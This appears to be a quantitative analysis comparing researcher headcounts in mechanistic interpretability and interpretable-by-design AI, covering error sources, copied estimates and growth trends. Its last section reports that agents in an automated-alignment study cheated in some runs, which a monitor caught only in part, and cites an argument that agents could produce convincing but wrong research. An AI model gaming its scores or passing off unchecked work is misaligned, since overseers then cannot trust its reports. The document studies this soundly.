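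Expressing by-design research as a share of the two fields' combined total removes some of the instability. The share is defined even when one field's count is zero, and it can't exceed 100%. It is 3% in the 2025 organisation count, and four more by-design researchers would raise it to 6%. It is 2–7% in the middle count and roughly a third to two thirds in the wide count. Using a share doesn't improve the underlying data, but it keeps an error of four people from looking like a dramatic change in the field.

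### Which errors matter most

The next table shows tests of five sources of error. Every test except the one for double counting starts from the 2025 organisation count and its ratio of 29.5.

| Source of error | Test | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of boundary | Use the wide count for 2025 instead | Divides it by 14 to 57 |
| Missing academics | Add the 31 named academics who build interpretable models, at a fifth of their time or full time | Divides it by 2.5 or 8.8 |
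| Hidden company teams | Add OpenAI's six authors to the by-design side, or 30 people from organisations with other labels to the mechanistic side | Divides it by 2.5 or multiplies it by 1.25 |
| Double counting | Lower the mechanistic agenda estimate from 360 to 200 | Divides it by 1.8 |
| Copied estimates | Use the unsourced figure of 50 for Anthropic instead of 40 | Multiplies it by 1.1 |

The choice of which work to count is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the ratio, though it isn't really an error. The narrow count shows how the AI safety community divides its effort and the wide count shows how machine learning as a whole does, so it is a mistake to quote a ratio without saying which of the two it describes.

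The uncertainty from missing academics overlaps with that from the choice of boundary, because most of the 31 work on tables, images or medical data and would be included only in the wide count.

The ratio depends more on which people are missing from the count than on how many. One commenter on the organisation count suggested it might be too low by 50–100%. For the ten interpretability organisations, that would mean 61 to 122 missing people. If they were split between the two fields in the same proportion as the people already listed, the ratio would stay at 29.5. If one in ten of them built interpretable models, the ratio would fall to between 14 and 17.

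Undisclosed company teams can bias the ratio in either direction, but double counting inflates only the mechanistic figure, because there are too few by-design entries to overlap. Most of the larger errors therefore inflate the ratio, so 29.5 is more likely to be too high than too low, even as a description of only the organisations that do safety research.

Copied estimates do the least damage to the ratio itself. They mainly make a figure look better supported than it is.

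### Shared authors and shared omissions

The organisation count and the agenda counts come from connected people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent. Stephen McAleese, who made the organisation count, also co-wrote *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. Neel Nanda, whose remark about "a couple of hundred people" is the main insider estimate for 2025, commented on a draft of that review. The 2024 team also started from the 2023 list, so the reviews aren't fresh surveys of the field. The early figures for AI safety as a whole have the same problem. McAleese's 2022 total was 277, and the reanalysis that found 267 reused his list.

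Shared authors don't have to mean shared numbers, however. Some groups have a size in both the 2024 review and McAleese's 2025 table, which makes it possible to check for copying:

| Group | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
|---|---|---|
| Cadenza Labs | 3 | 3 |
| EleutherAI | 6 (interpretability only) | 5 |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 10 |
| FAR AI | 25 | 15 |
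| Transluce | 6 | 15 |
| Center for AI Safety | 10–50 | 5 |
| Apart Research | 1–10 | 30 |

The figures agree closely for three groups and differ widely for the other four, so McAleese clearly didn't copy all of the review's numbers. Growth over the intervening year could explain the difference for Transluce, a young organisation, but FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety would have had to shrink. The differences also suggest that two informed guesses about the same group often differ by a factor of two or more.

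The two methods are less independent in which researchers they miss, because both rely largely on groups already known in AI safety circles. Both are likely to miss an academic who builds rule lists for hospitals, for example. When both find very few by-design researchers, the second result therefore adds little evidence to the first.

The estimates for mechanistic interpretability are easier to check because two sources don't rely on the safety lists. Anthropic published the size of its own team, and Khanbayov and Kurban took their paper counts from conference programmes. There is no comparable check on the number of people who build interpretable language models, which is the total that affects the ratio most.

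The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* cites McAleese's 2025 post as its data source and puts the whole safety field, technical and non-technical, at about 400 people in 2022, 650 in 2023, 900 in 2024 and 1,100 in 2025. Only the 2022 and 2025 figures are in the post. The founding dates and sizes in McAleese's tables imply about 900 for 2023 and 1,070 for 2024. A straight line between 400 and 1,100 would pass through 633 and 867, so a person or a language model may have interpolated the missing years and rounded the results. The page also pairs the 1,100 people with "70+ orgs", although 70 is the number of technical organisations alone.

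The wiki page repeats McAleese's estimate, so citing it as a second source would only appear to confirm the estimate. It would also produce a smooth growth curve in which two points are invented. The totals aren't broken down by topic, so they don't affect the ratio.

### Which trends hold up

Mechanistic interpretability grew between 2020 and 2025 by every available measure, including venture funding and the number of organisations, agendas and conference papers. Relabelling explains some of the increase in papers, but not the growth of Anthropic's team, which came from hiring.

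The rate of growth is much less certain. The agenda estimates are compatible with growth of only 12% a year from 2023 to 2025, while the number of conference papers rose by 270% from 2024 to 2025.

Mechanistic interpretability is also the larger field under the narrow and middle counts in every year from 2023 to 2025, and this conclusion is hard to overturn. For 2025, moving Tegmark's group and Tilde, which have ten people between them, to the by-design side reduces the mechanistic count from 118 FTEs to 108. The by-design count rises to 35 if it also includes nine people at Guide Labs instead of four, all ten of Conjecture's FTEs and OpenAI's six authors. The ratio is then 3.1. Adding the 31 named academics to the by-design side as full-time researchers lowers it to 1.6, though most of them belong only in the wide count. The ratio falls to about 1 only if all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are also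 removed from the mechanistic side.

The wide count gives a lower ratio than the narrower counts in each year that has both figures, and a difference in the work behind each paper is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If every mechanistic paper took six person-years and every by-design paper took one, the top of the wide range for 2025 would rise from 2 to about 12, still well below 29.5.

Whether the ratio rose or fell is another matter, because the answer changes with the method:

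| Measure | Earlier ratio | Later ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, constant size | 29.5 in 2024 | 29.5 in 2025 |
| Organisations, straight-line growth | 52 in 2024 | 29.5 in 2025 |
| Agendas | 7 in 2023 | At least 10 in 2024 |
| Web of Science papers | 0.18 in 2023 | 0.36 in 2024 |
| Venture spending | 0.75 in 2024 | 25 in 2026 |

The fall in the second row comes entirely from the assumption that Guide Labs grew from one person to four. The rise in the third row could come from a change in how the reviewers rounded, since the estimate for Conjecture went from "11?" to 1–10. The rise in venture spending reflects a real difference, since Goodfire raised far more money than Guide Labs, but one company's funding round is weak evidence of how many people work in either field.

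Which field grew faster between 2023 and 2024 depends on which papers are counted. Web of Science results for "mechanistic interpretability" rose by a factor of 2.6 and those for "interpretable artificial intelligence" by 1.25. At the five large conferences, mechanistic papers roughly doubled, from 13 to 27, while the known concept bottleneck papers tripled, from two to six. With so few conference papers, one productive research group could account for the difference.

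For 2026, it is unclear even whether the number of mechanistic interpretability researchers rose or fell, because the answer depends on whether the people at DeepMind and Anthropic who moved to practical safety work are still counted.

### When agents do some of the research

Headcount is a good measure of effort only if people do the work and one researcher's year is roughly comparable to another's. AI agents now weaken the link between headcount and effort. Arb Research labelled its 2025 figures for the share of company staff working on safety "Not counting the AIs".

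In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of one kind of safety research can be done by AI agents. They asked teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce a specific failure, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small language model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and used the model's score to choose what to try next. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each idea.

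The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while a researcher was paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128, less than one hour of a researcher's time, excluding the chips and the initial literature review.

Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favors the agents in two ways. People could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The task was to retrain models so that they behave better, which is neither mechanistic interpretability nor interpretable-by-design research. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a team's headcount as a measure of how much research it can do. An agent that ran all year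 at $4 an hour would cost about $35,000 and would not appear in any of the headcounts.

If agents multiplied the output of both fields equally, the ratio would stay the same. Otherwise,

ratio of effort = ratio of people × (mechanistic multiplier ÷ by-design multiplier).

The ratio of 118 people in mechanistic work to 4 in by-design work is 29.5. Applying a multiplier of 3 to mechanistic work and 1.5 to by-design work would raise it to 59, and swapping the multipliers would lower it to 14.8. Nobody has measured either multiplier, and there are reasons to expect either one to be larger than the other.

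Mechanistic researchers usually start from a trained model, so their agents can run many experiments that each take little compute. Agents that design interpretable language models have to train a model for each experiment. If each attempt were limited to half an hour on a single chip, they could test ideas only on small models. The final training run for Steerling-8B took an estimated 45,000 chip-hours, which is 90,000 times as much compute.

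On the other hand, by-design results may be easier to score. A program can check whether a model predicts its concepts accurately and performs well on standard tests, and agents can then improve on those scores. It is harder to check whether an explanation of a circuit is correct. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks for this reason. They contrast these failures with hard-to-supervise problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't say, which is one of the fourteen interpretability agendas in Arb Research's catalogue.

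*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are difficult to judge. Agents could therefore produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, but that figure leaves out any cheating the monitor missed.

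It would therefore be a mistake to add agents to the FTE totals by treating each one as a fixed number of researchers. A hundred agents that produced plausible but wrong accounts of circuits would increase the apparent effort on mechanistic interpretability and might set the field back. A more useful count for 2026 would report people, agent-hours and computing costs separately, and record how much of the agents' work somebody had checked. No AI company or startup in either field publishes those figures, so outsiders can't tell whether a team of four is now doing the work of four people or of forty.
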